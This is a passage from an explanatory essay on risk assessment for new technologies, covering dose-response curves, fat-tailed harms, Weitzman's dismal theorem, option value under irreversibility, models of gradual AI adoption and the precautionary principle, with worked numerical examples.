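Toxicologists have often lacked the data to work out how harm changes with dose. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* contrasts two rat studies of related chemicals. One had 15 dose levels, from 0.002 to 1.47 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, with 60 males and 60 females at each, and the assessors considered it suitable for fitting a dose-response curve. The other had only two doses and no untreated animals for comparison. Detailed data are expensive to collect. *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors* uses an experiment on 20,328 mice with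 seven usable doses, and notes that few chemical datasets are detailed enough for general comparisons of models. Even a careful experiment can miss a threshold that lies outside its dose range. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* describes a study of acrylamide in which some tumours appeared at the lowest dose, so the researchers could not identify a safe level.

Roads are one of the best-documented cases outside toxicology. From 1958 to 1960, the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) ran lorries around test loops in Illinois until the surfaces wore out. Addis and Whitmarsh (1981) explain in *Relative Damaging Power of Wheel Loads in Mixed Traffic* that each section of road carried wheel loads of only one size. Engineers could therefore count how many passes of a light or a heavy wheel brought the same kind of road to the same state of failure.

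The results are usually taken to mean that wear grows with the fourth power of the load. Under that rule, doubling the load on an axle from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds multiplies the wear by about 16, according to *Pavement*, a chapter of a US government study of truck size and weight. Later research suggests an exponent closer to three, which would make the factor about 8. Jensen's inequality applies here too. If half the axles carry 5,000 pounds and half carry 15,000, the road wears out 2.6 times as fast under the fourth-power rule as it would if every axle carried 10,000. Under a third-power rule, it wears out 1.75 times as fast.

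The exponent is uncertain. AASHO ran the test at a single site with a harsh winter, and most of the damage came during and just after the spring thaw, when the ground was weak. Addis and Whitmarsh also objected that real roads carry light and heavy wheels in random order. When they recalculated the damage for mixed traffic, no single exponent fitted. The effective exponents ranged from about 3 to over 6 and were highest for heavy wheels on weak roads. At an exponent of 6, doubling the load multiplies the wear by 64. The range is wide for anyone setting a road tax, but every exponent in it is well above 1, so the finding that wear is convex is much more secure than any particular figure.

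The relationship between load and damage also depends on the kind of damage. *Pavement* gives theoretical estimates for a triple-trailer truck whose axle loads rise 18%, from 17,000 to 20,000 pounds. Fatigue damage rises by 70% on concrete roads and 53% on asphalt, but rutting in asphalt rises by only 18%, in proportion to the load.

The damage depends more on the load on each axle than on the truck's total weight, so engineers can reduce it by spreading the weight over more axles. In the same estimates, a 90,000-pound truck with six axles does less fatigue damage to either kind of road than an 80,000-pound truck with five, though it causes slightly more rutting.

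AASHO could determine which way the curve bent because it was able to destroy the roads it was testing. Where destructive testing isn't possible, a developer can expand in stages and measure harm at each stage, which shows the curve's shape up to the largest scale reached so far. Beyond that scale, the best evidence is usually knowledge of the mechanism, such as how many patients the neighbouring hospitals could take or how many failed systems the repair crews could handle at once.

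## When rare events dominate the average

A developer who expands in stages usually summarises the harm at each stage as an average, such as injuries per thousand users. This works well when the worst outcome is only a few times worse than a typical one. If the worst outcome can be thousands of times worse, the observed average is often far too low, even when exposure never changes.

### Thin and fat tails

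The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme. Adult height has thin tails, so the tallest of a thousand adults is usually less than a quarter taller than the average person and barely affects the average. In a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly, and extreme outcomes can dominate the total. If one of a thousand people is a billionaire, that person probably owns more than the other 999 combined.

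The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible outcome is 1, the chance that an outcome $X$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha},$$

where a smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a fatter tail. Suppose the harm from each accident with some technology follows this distribution with $\alpha=1.1$. Half of all accidents do less than about 1.9 units of harm. The mean is much higher:

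$$\int_1^\infty x\cdot 1.1\,x^{-2.1}\,dx=\frac{1.1}{0.1}=11.$$

Only 7% of accidents exceed 11, so about 93% do less harm than the mean.

The same integral, started at a level $t$ instead of 1, shows that accidents worse than $t$ account for a share $t^{-0.1}$ of all the harm. The worst 1% of accidents, those above about 66, account for about two thirds of the harm. Accidents above 1,024 account for exactly half, although only one accident in 2,048 is that bad.

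| Exponent α | Median | Mean | Accidents below the mean | Share of all harm from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 93% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 81% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 70% | 5% |

The typical accident is similar in every row, but the mean is seven times higher in the top row than in the bottom. When the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as more records are collected.

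### Why a sample usually understates the mean

Suppose an assessor has records of 100 accidents from the distribution with $\alpha=1.1$. There is a 95% chance that none of them exceeds 1,024. The records then omit the range that supplies half the mean, and such samples average about 5.5. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single accident above 1,024 is enough to push the average above the true mean of 11. If many assessors each drew a sample, their estimates would be correct on average, but only because a few very large overestimates would offset many underestimates. A single assessor will probably underestimate the mean.

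More data helps only slowly. With 1,000 accidents, there is still a 61% chance that none exceeds 1,024. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calculated how many observations an average needs to be as stable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. Several hundred are enough when the exponent is 1.5. It takes about 100 billion for tails like those behind the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, and the tail in the accident example is slightly fatter than that.

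An assessor can't conclude from a long run of small accidents that the tail is thin, because a fat-tailed process also produces long quiet periods. One enormous accident, however, can rule out a thin tail. Taleb gives the example of the Argentine stock market, where one day's fall on 12 August 2019 revealed a much fatter tail than the earlier data had suggested.

He also objects to the common practice of comparing risks by their past death counts. Very few Americans have died of Ebola, and commentators have argued from this that people should worry more about ladders or bedsheets. Last year's deaths from bedsheets are a good guide to next year's, since one person's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Ebola can spread, so one year's low death count is little help in estimating how bad the worst year could be. This is a strong objection to using last year's count as an estimate of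 the risk, but anyone who accepts it still has to find out how bad an epidemic could get and how likely a bad one is.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes no amount of data would settle the matter. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, combines uncertainty about a probability distribution with the utility function used earlier for the halving gamble.

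Let consumption today be 1 and consumption in the future be $C$. Weitzman worked with the logarithm of $C$, so that halving and doubling are steps of equal size:

$$\log C=\mu+sZ.$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected change, $Z$ is a random shock from a known distribution such as a bell curve, and $s$ is the scale, which determines how far outcomes spread. Nobody knows $s$, so analysts can only estimate it from a limited number of observations.

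Uncertainty about the scale makes the tail fatter. Suppose $s$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and consider an outcome at least 6 units below the expected value. If $s=1$, this almost never happens. If $s=3$, it happens 2.3% of the time, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. Using the average scale of 2 would give 0.13%, roughly an eighth of the right answer. For an outcome at least 10 units below, using the average scale understates the chance about 750-fold.

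With only two possible scales, the tail is still thin. But a finite set of observations can't exclude any large value of $s$, so Weitzman averaged over all possible values, giving less weight to larger ones. This turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail, like the Pareto distribution. The exponent is roughly the number of observations plus a number representing the strength of prior knowledge. More data makes the tail fall faster, but never as fast as an exponential.

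The value of an extra unit of consumption is $C^{-\gamma}$, which rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. This value grows exponentially with the size of the fall in $\log C$, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. However high the power, the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and if γ is above 1, so is the expected loss of utility.

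The table compares the shrinking probabilities with the growing losses for γ = 2. Probabilities are relative to that of a fall to a tenth of today's consumption, so a fall to 10⁻ᵏ of today's consumption has a relative probability of 1/k¹⁰.

| Consumption falls to | Approximate utility lost | Relative probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.01 |
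| $10^{-10}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 1 |
| $10^{-20}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{7}$ |

The products shrink from the first row to the second but then grow without limit, so an analyst who stopped at the second row might decide that the rest of the tail is too unlikely to matter.

Nobody can live on a ten-thousandth of today's consumption, let alone on $10^{-20}$ of it. Weitzman therefore set a lower bound on consumption, $D$, below which people starve. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Someone who would give up 0.1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death values a statistical life at $\lambda=100$ years' consumption. If γ = 2 and death has a utility of zero, then $\lambda=1/D-1$, which puts the lower bound at about 1% of today's consumption.

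The bound removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on $\lambda$. With γ = 2, the share of consumption $w$ that a society would give up to avoid a probability $q$ of total catastrophe is

$$w=\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}.$$

Weitzman's example has $q=0.5\%$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, which implies giving up 83% of all consumption. If $\lambda$ is 100, the answer is 33%. He thought 100 was roughly right for one person's life, but that the loss of civilisation, or of all life on Earth, might call for a much larger number. He also thought that, at best, anyone could estimate $\lambda$ to within a factor of ten. An error of that size could change the answer from 33% to 83%.

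The theorem doesn't apply to every new technology. Weitzman accepted that strong prior knowledge can limit the possible damage. He thought genetically modified crops were much less dangerous than climate change, because evolution has already tested countless combinations of genes and the modified plants are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He described this as little more than intuition, but it illustrates the kind of knowledge that would exempt a technology from the theorem.

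### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who developed the best-known economic model of climate change, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that it holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings. They first plan for earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, and so on. Under weak dominance, including rarer earthquakes changes the recommended distance, but the distance eventually converges. Under strong dominance, which the dismal theorem requires, it never converges and there is no best policy.

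Rare events dominate the average only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition unrealistic. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the unbounded utility function implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in $10^{1,000,000}$, but real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

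He also estimated the tail exponent, using output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. It was about 4 for ten-year falls of more than 15%, and 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. He took 3 as a working value and concluded that the theorem would need a γ of at least 4. That seems slightly too high, because the expected value of $C^{-\gamma}$ becomes infinite once γ reaches the tail exponent, in this case 3. But even a γ of 3 is well above the estimates of 1 to 1.5 discussed earlier.

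This evidence counts against the theorem for disasters like those in the data, which were mostly wars and commodity shocks in single countries. It is much weaker for a global catastrophe, because none happened in those years and a ruined country could still trade with its neighbours or get help from them. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Estimating the worst case from this record has the same problem as estimating mean harm from 100 accidents.

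Weitzman had already answered the first version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that he cared more about the underlying ideas than the particular mathematics. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his model. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, then Nordhaus's conclusions about climate policy also depend on a doubtful choice of function. This is a fair point about Nordhaus's model, but it doesn't justify the infinite result.

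Nordhaus also objected that the theorem includes no policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would be irrelevant to any decision. The economist Antony Millner examined this and other criticisms in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He agreed that an infinite value for one extra unit of future consumption shows only that some saving is worthwhile. If people could store consumption safely, a finite amount would be enough. But he doubted that anyone can guarantee such a store against a climate catastrophe.

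When Millner instead let policy change the probabilities of different temperatures, he recovered a version of the theorem. With the damage formula from Nordhaus's model and a common theoretical distribution for warming, the expected loss is infinite if γ is above 1.5. A policy that thinned the tail enough to make the expected loss finite would then be better than any policy that didn't. He concluded that only the criticisms of the utility function succeed, and that they leave economists to work out how bad a catastrophe would be.

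The remaining part of the theorem is a claim about evidence. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted two curves to the same estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Bell curve (thin tail) |
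|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

At 10°C the fat-tailed curve gives a probability 20,000 times higher, and data from ordinary conditions can't show which curve is right. Physical knowledge can help. Nordhaus used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would rule out strong dominance. But limiting the temperature does not by itself limit the damage. The formula in Nordhaus's model, which he never intended for such extremes, puts the loss at 10°C of warming at 19% of output. Weitzman found that implausibly mild, and noted that a fat tail for temperature has little effect on policy unless damage rises much more steeply. An analyst therefore has to assume both the probability and the damage in a range that nobody has observed. This supports the premise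 that, for some technologies, nobody can show that the probability of disaster is below break-even.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Nordhaus's asteroid is an example of a more general problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for $10 and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Suppose his victim thinks there is one chance in $10^{15}$ that he can do it. If he threatens $10^{18}$ people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is 1,000, so the victim should apparently pay. Treating larger threats as less believable only helps if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of people grows, because the mugger can always name a larger number.

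Someone could use the same trick against any technology. A large enough loss $L$ in the break-even formula makes the break-even probability arbitrarily small, and nobody can show that an imagined disaster is even less likely. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every solution to this problem has an unwelcome consequence, including the obvious one of ignoring very small probabilities.

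In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap looks like an improvement because the gain is large and the added risk is tiny. After 50,000 swaps, the person's ticket offers $10^{50,000}$ years but has less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

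A theory that ranks each ticket above the one before it, and the last above the first, is what they call reckless. Anyone following it would give up any sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is timid, because following it means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the rule that an option which beats a second one must also beat everything the second one beats.

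Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Setting a limit makes it timid, which also has odd results. For example, if the universe is already close to the limit because of wonderful events in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be worth almost nothing.

Ignoring improbable outcomes is also timid, and the results can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas note that ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each improbable enough to ignore. Regulators would have a similar problem if they ignored any risk below 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 laboratories each applied to run an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the regulators would approve every application, and the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

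The paradox also applies to losses. The unbounded utility function in the dismal theorem is reckless about them, so a society using it would spend $10 trillion to stop an almost impossible asteroid. Weitzman's lower bound makes the function timid, because no further harm counts once a disaster has pushed consumption down to $D$. A society following this rule would let the disaster become a million times worse to cut its probability from 1% to 0.99%. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

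They don't solve the paradox, which is most troubling when the whole case against a technology depends on a probability like one in $10^{15}$. In Weitzman's 83% example, the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 200. People often buy insurance against risks of that size, so someone can take such a risk seriously and still refuse to pay the mugger.

### Benefits can have fat tails too

New technologies can also turn out far better than anyone expected, so a technology assessment has to consider what might go right as well as what might go wrong. Weitzman said that he concentrated on what might go wrong because he was stress-testing standard climate economics.

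The tails of the benefit and harm distributions cancel only if they match almost perfectly, and an assessor will rarely have enough data to tell whether they do. Suppose a technology's benefits and harms both follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. Each has a mean of 11, so the expected net value is zero. If the exponent for harm is 1.05 instead, the median harm rises only from 1.88 to 1.94, but the mean rises to 21 and the expected net value falls to -10. Making the same change to benefits instead would raise the expected net value to 10. In 1,000 trials, an assessor should expect about 6 outcomes above 100 with an exponent of 1.1 and about 8 with an exponent of 1.05, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. If both exponents are 1 or less, the expected net value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

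Diminishing marginal utility can also stop large gains from cancelling large losses. With γ = 2, the ceiling described earlier keeps any gain below 1 unit of utility, while a fall to 1% of current consumption lowers utility by 99 units. A fat tail of extra consumption therefore does little to offset a fat tail of losses. With logarithmic utility, a hundredfold gain offsets an equally likely hundredfold fall. The ceiling under γ = 2 doesn't apply if the benefit is survival rather than consumption, so a technology that might prevent a catastrophe could have a tail of benefits as important as its tail of harms.

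The case for experimenting is strongest when the benefits are fat-tailed and the possible loss has a known limit. Suppose a laboratory can test a new compound for 5 units, and the payoff follows the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1. About 83% of tests will lose money, and a short record will probably make the programme look like a failure. Yet the average payoff is 11 units, so each test gains 6 on average. A presumption against such tests would be a mistake, because a short record can hide rare large gains just as it can hide rare large losses. This argument requires that the loss never exceed the 5 units spent, so it fails if a test could release something that nobody can contain.

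## When a mistake cannot be undone

A laboratory that wastes 5 units on a useless compound can try another one, but it can't get back to where it started if a compound escapes and spreads. The break-even formula leaves out part of this difference because it compares deploying a technology only with never deploying it, when people can often wait, learn more and decide later.

### What waiting is worth

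Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed a decision about wild land that people could develop but never restore. They assumed that people would learn more over time about what the preserved land was worth. Even a planner with no aversion to risk should then give preservation some extra value, because preserved land can still be developed later. This is called option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

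Consider a technology that is benign with probability 95%, in which case it yields 10 units in each of two periods. Otherwise, deploying it in either period causes a permanent loss of 300. Deploying it at once is worth

$$0.95\times 20-0.05\times 300=19-15=+4,$$

so it passes an expected-value test. Now suppose that one period of study would reveal the truth. A planner who waits will deploy the technology in the second period if it is benign and never deploy it if it isn't, which is worth

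$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times 0=9.5.$$

Waiting gives up a whole period of benefits and is still worth more than twice as much.

The case for waiting depends on the planner learning something from the study and on the loss being permanent. If she learns nothing, she reaches the second period with the same odds and only one period of benefits left. Deploying then would be worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so she would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. If a recall could cap the loss at 20, deploying now would be worth 19 − 1 = 18.

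| Situation | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Study reveals the truth, loss is permanent | 4 | 9.5 |
| Study reveals nothing, loss is permanent | 4 | 0 |
| Study reveals the truth, recall caps the loss at 20 | 18 | 9.5 |

The OECD accordingly lists three ingredients of this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Waiting for the study can be better than deploying now even if the study misses some harmful technologies. If it detects a harmful technology with probability $r$ and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth $9.5-15(1-r)$ as long as that is positive. This exceeds 4, the value of deploying now, when $r$ is above about 63%. A planner who expects the study to miss half of all harmful technologies should therefore deploy now.

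Being able to wait also changes what a defender of the technology has to show. Deploying now breaks even with never deploying if the probability of harm is 20/320, or about 6%. It breaks even with waiting for a reliable study if the probability is 10/310, or about 3%, because deploying now instead of waiting gains only the first period's benefits. Proving that the probability of harm is 5% would therefore show that deploying now is better than never deploying, but not that it is better than waiting.

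Option value differs from the most the planner should pay for the study. Hanemann (1989) makes this distinction in general terms in *Information and the concept of option value*. In the example, learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9.5, so the option value is 9.5. But without the study the planner would have deployed at once, with an expected value of 4, so she should pay at most 5.5 for it.

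### Why only bad news counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) applies the same reasoning to business investment to explain why firms all stop investing at once. If a firm can't recover the money it spends on a factory, it may wait for more information before building, so events that leave many firms uncertain can produce a slump.

Bernanke's 1980 working paper says that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the two-period example, delay costs 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and the expected mistake is 0.05 × 300 = 15, so the planner should wait. The difference is 5.5, as before.

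This rule doesn't depend on how large the later benefits are if the technology turns out well, which the economist Yishay Maoz calls the "Bad News Principle". In that case the planner will deploy the technology in the second period anyway, so she gets the later benefits whether or not she waits. If the second period's benefit rises from 10 to 1,000, deploying now is worth 944.5 and waiting is worth 950, so waiting is still better by 5.5. Enormous long-run benefits are therefore a reason to deploy a technology eventually, but not to deploy it this year.

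Bernanke proved that a wider spread of possible bad news makes waiting more attractive even to people who enjoy risk, so the principle doesn't rely on risk aversion. He also noted that uncertainty doesn't have this effect if nobody expects to reduce it soon. To justify delaying a technology, critics therefore have to say what people would learn in the meantime, as well as how little anyone knows now.

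### Adopting a technology gradually

Governments can often let some industries adopt a technology before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled this choice with generative AI in mind. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the harm begins at a random time, and each sector then using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power. Some of those sectors can't switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

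The planner in the model is risk-neutral and learns as time passes without a disaster. If the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of 10% a year, then ten uneventful years reduce the probability to 8.4% and twenty reduce it to 3.3%. The planner learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

A sector should adopt it once the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss from getting stuck:

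$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O\;>\;\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

$Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates. The number α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage a disaster would do there. On the right, μ is the current probability of an eventual disaster, λ is its arrival rate, η is the chance of getting stuck, and ρ is the discount rate. The bracket is the sum of the old technology's lost output and the net damage over all future years.

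Suppose α = 1 and the new technology is already 50% better than the old one. The old one improves by 1% a year and the new one by 2%, the discount rate is 5%, and half of the sectors would get stuck. In a sector where the damage would be 1.2 times the new technology's output, the yearly gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.35, so the sector should adopt the new technology at once. Where the damage would be twice the output, the expected loss is 0.75, so the sector should wait about four years. Acemoglu and Lensman found that it is usually best to adopt slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

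Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. If the new technology in this example improves by 4% a year instead of 2%, the more dangerous sector should wait more than nine years instead of four. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging. It also shifts most of the benefits into the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In the published version, they specify that the result holds only if the damage is large. The result also depends on their assumption that damage rises in proportion to capability, which would be false if a technology became safer as it improved.

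In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If the government can set only one tax for everyone, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may still help.

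### Risks that people discover only through use

Someone could object that we learn nothing about many technologies by waiting. Nobody discovered how social media affects teenagers by studying it before teenagers used it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use.

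Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examined the opposite case, in which regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and the case for speed is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. This is a serious objection to any general policy of delay, and it matches the row in the table where study reveals nothing and deploying now is the better choice.

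But early discovery helps only if people can act on it. When deployment causes a permanent loss of 300, finding out a period sooner saves nothing. Full deployment is also not the only way to learn from use. Suppose the planner deploys the technology at 1% of full scale in the first period, and this reveals the truth. If harm is proportional to scale, the trial plan is worth

$$0.95\times(0.1+10)-0.05\times 3\approx 9.4,$$

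which is almost as good as a perfect study. If the harm spreads by itself, the trial causes the full loss of 300, and the plan is worth about −5.4. The objection is therefore strongest for technologies whose early harms stay small and visible. It is weakest for a self-spreading organism, where the first use may be the irreversible one.

Delaying a technology can also cause irreversible losses. If a patient dies during a drug's extra year of testing, its later approval cannot help them. The two-period example already counts the first-period benefits lost by waiting, but it assumes that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose an epidemic has a 2% chance of striking in that period and causing a permanent loss of 300 that the technology would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 0.02 × 300 = 3.5, slightly less than deploying now.

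The OECD notes that money spent on a fishing fleet is hard to recover because the fleet has few other uses, and that the same can be true of equipment people buy to prevent harm. Delay may also discourage the people who would have developed a technology. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. An assessor who counts only the irreversible harms of going ahead will therefore overestimate the value of waiting.

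### Local harm and ruin

Ruin is a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible, so nobody can learn from it. *The Precautionary Principle*, by Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, argues that the risk of ruin needs its own rule. Under this rule, if people suspect that an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the action's supporters must provide the proof. The paper applies the rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and ruin it, and accepts cost-benefit analysis for other risks.

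They classify risks by how far the harm can spread and by the shape of its tail:

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, if people calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

This is their answer to the complaint that precaution would forbid crossing the road. A pedestrian who makes a fatal mistake doesn't cause everyone else to make it, and other people may even become more careful. Local failures of this kind help a society improve. Their argument also exempts vaccines, and antibiotics as long as their use stays limited.

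Taleb and his co-authors put nuclear power and genetically modified crops in different categories. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied the risks extensively and the damage from a single plant is far from global. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of a small number of plants, though Taleb and his co-authors would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power in large quantities. They argue that modified crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas, so an unexpected flaw could affect much of the world's food.

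The distinction between local and spreading harm is useful, but it doesn't settle the case against modified crops, because a modified gene has to survive and spread outside farms before it can harm ecosystems worldwide. Weitzman thought this unlikely because modified plants would compete poorly with wild ones. Taleb and his co-authors reply that natural selection removes harmful changes while they are still local, whereas companies put a new crop into millions of fields before selection has time to remove them.

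Deciding between these views requires knowledge of biology. Taleb and his co-authors disagree, and compare a demand for biological expertise to asking whether someone who calculates the odds at roulette is a carpenter. But a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog pointed out that a carpenter could say whether the wheel is level. Gelman was broadly sympathetic to the paper. He agreed that people should treat risks that affect everyone at once differently from risks that affect people separately, but he was sceptical of arguments based on the burden of proof or near-certainty.

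The paper also discusses only briefly what people would lose under a ban. It compares growing modified crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argues that better economic and agricultural policies could reduce hunger without the risk. That may be true, but people would still have to adopt those policies. Another commenter on Gelman's blog cited a review by Klümper and Qaim, which found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% on average.

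### Do small risks of ruin always add up?

Taleb and his co-authors give two arguments for refusing even a tiny risk of ruin. One is that tiny risks accumulate. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in 10,000 independent actions is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

After 50,000 actions it is above 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

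The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion requires the risks to stay about the same size. Suppose people get better at managing them, so that each risk is 1% smaller than the one before. The risks then add up to 1/10,000 × 100 = 1%, and the chance of ruin never exceeds 1%, however many actions people take. In general, if the risks are independent and none is certain to cause ruin, people have some chance of surviving for ever if and only if the sum of all the risks is finite.

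Ruin can be certain eventually but too far off to matter. If the $n$-th action has a $1/(10{,}000\,n)$ risk of ruin, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin eventually happens with probability 1. But it would take more than $10^{3000}$ actions for the chance of ruin to reach one half.

Accumulation also does not make any single action more dangerous. Someone who has survived 9,999 risks of 1 in 10,000 still faces a 1 in 10,000 chance on the next one, not 63%. Officials should therefore judge an approval rule by all the actions it would permit, as in the earlier example of 1,000 laboratories that each pass a safety test. They need to know how many such actions there will be and whether the risk of each is falling. That risk could rise if a technology gains users or becomes more powerful.

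Refusing to take any risk of ruin can also leave people less safe. Suppose natural disasters give humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year, so it can expect to last about 1,000 years. A new technology has a one-off 1% chance of causing ruin, but if it doesn't, it will halve the yearly risk. With it, humanity can expect to last about 0.99 × 2,000 = 1,980 years. A strict ban on risks of ruin would still reject the technology. Taleb and his co-authors distrust such remedies because they may bring new risks, and would rather remove the cause of the danger. That is good advice when people are the cause, but it offers little protection against natural dangers such as asteroids.

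### Treating ruin as an infinite loss

Their other argument is that ruin lasts for ever, so the total harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss works only if some option carries no risk of ruin. If every option carries some risk, they all have the same infinite expected loss. A 1 in 10 chance of ruin then looks no worse than a 1 in a billion chance, although anyone would prefer the second. People could instead choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but then they would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce that probability by one part in a trillion.

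Taleb and his co-authors try to avoid the problem by treating some risks as practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so they think ordinary variations can't be ruinous. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than the number of variations makes it seem, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that the Earth survived, even if that was mostly luck.

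It is doubtful that ruin is an infinite loss. A commenter on Gelman's blog argued that ruin prevents further gains, so the loss is finite if those gains would have been finite. Suppose each future year is worth 1 unit and humanity would otherwise last 1,000 years. A 1 in 10,000 chance of immediate ruin is then an expected loss of 0.1 units, which a modest benefit could justify. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, the same risk is an expected loss of 100,000 units. Treating the loss as very large but finite can therefore still justify strong precautions against ruin, and it lets people compare one risk with another.

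### A bet that grows on average and shrinks for most players

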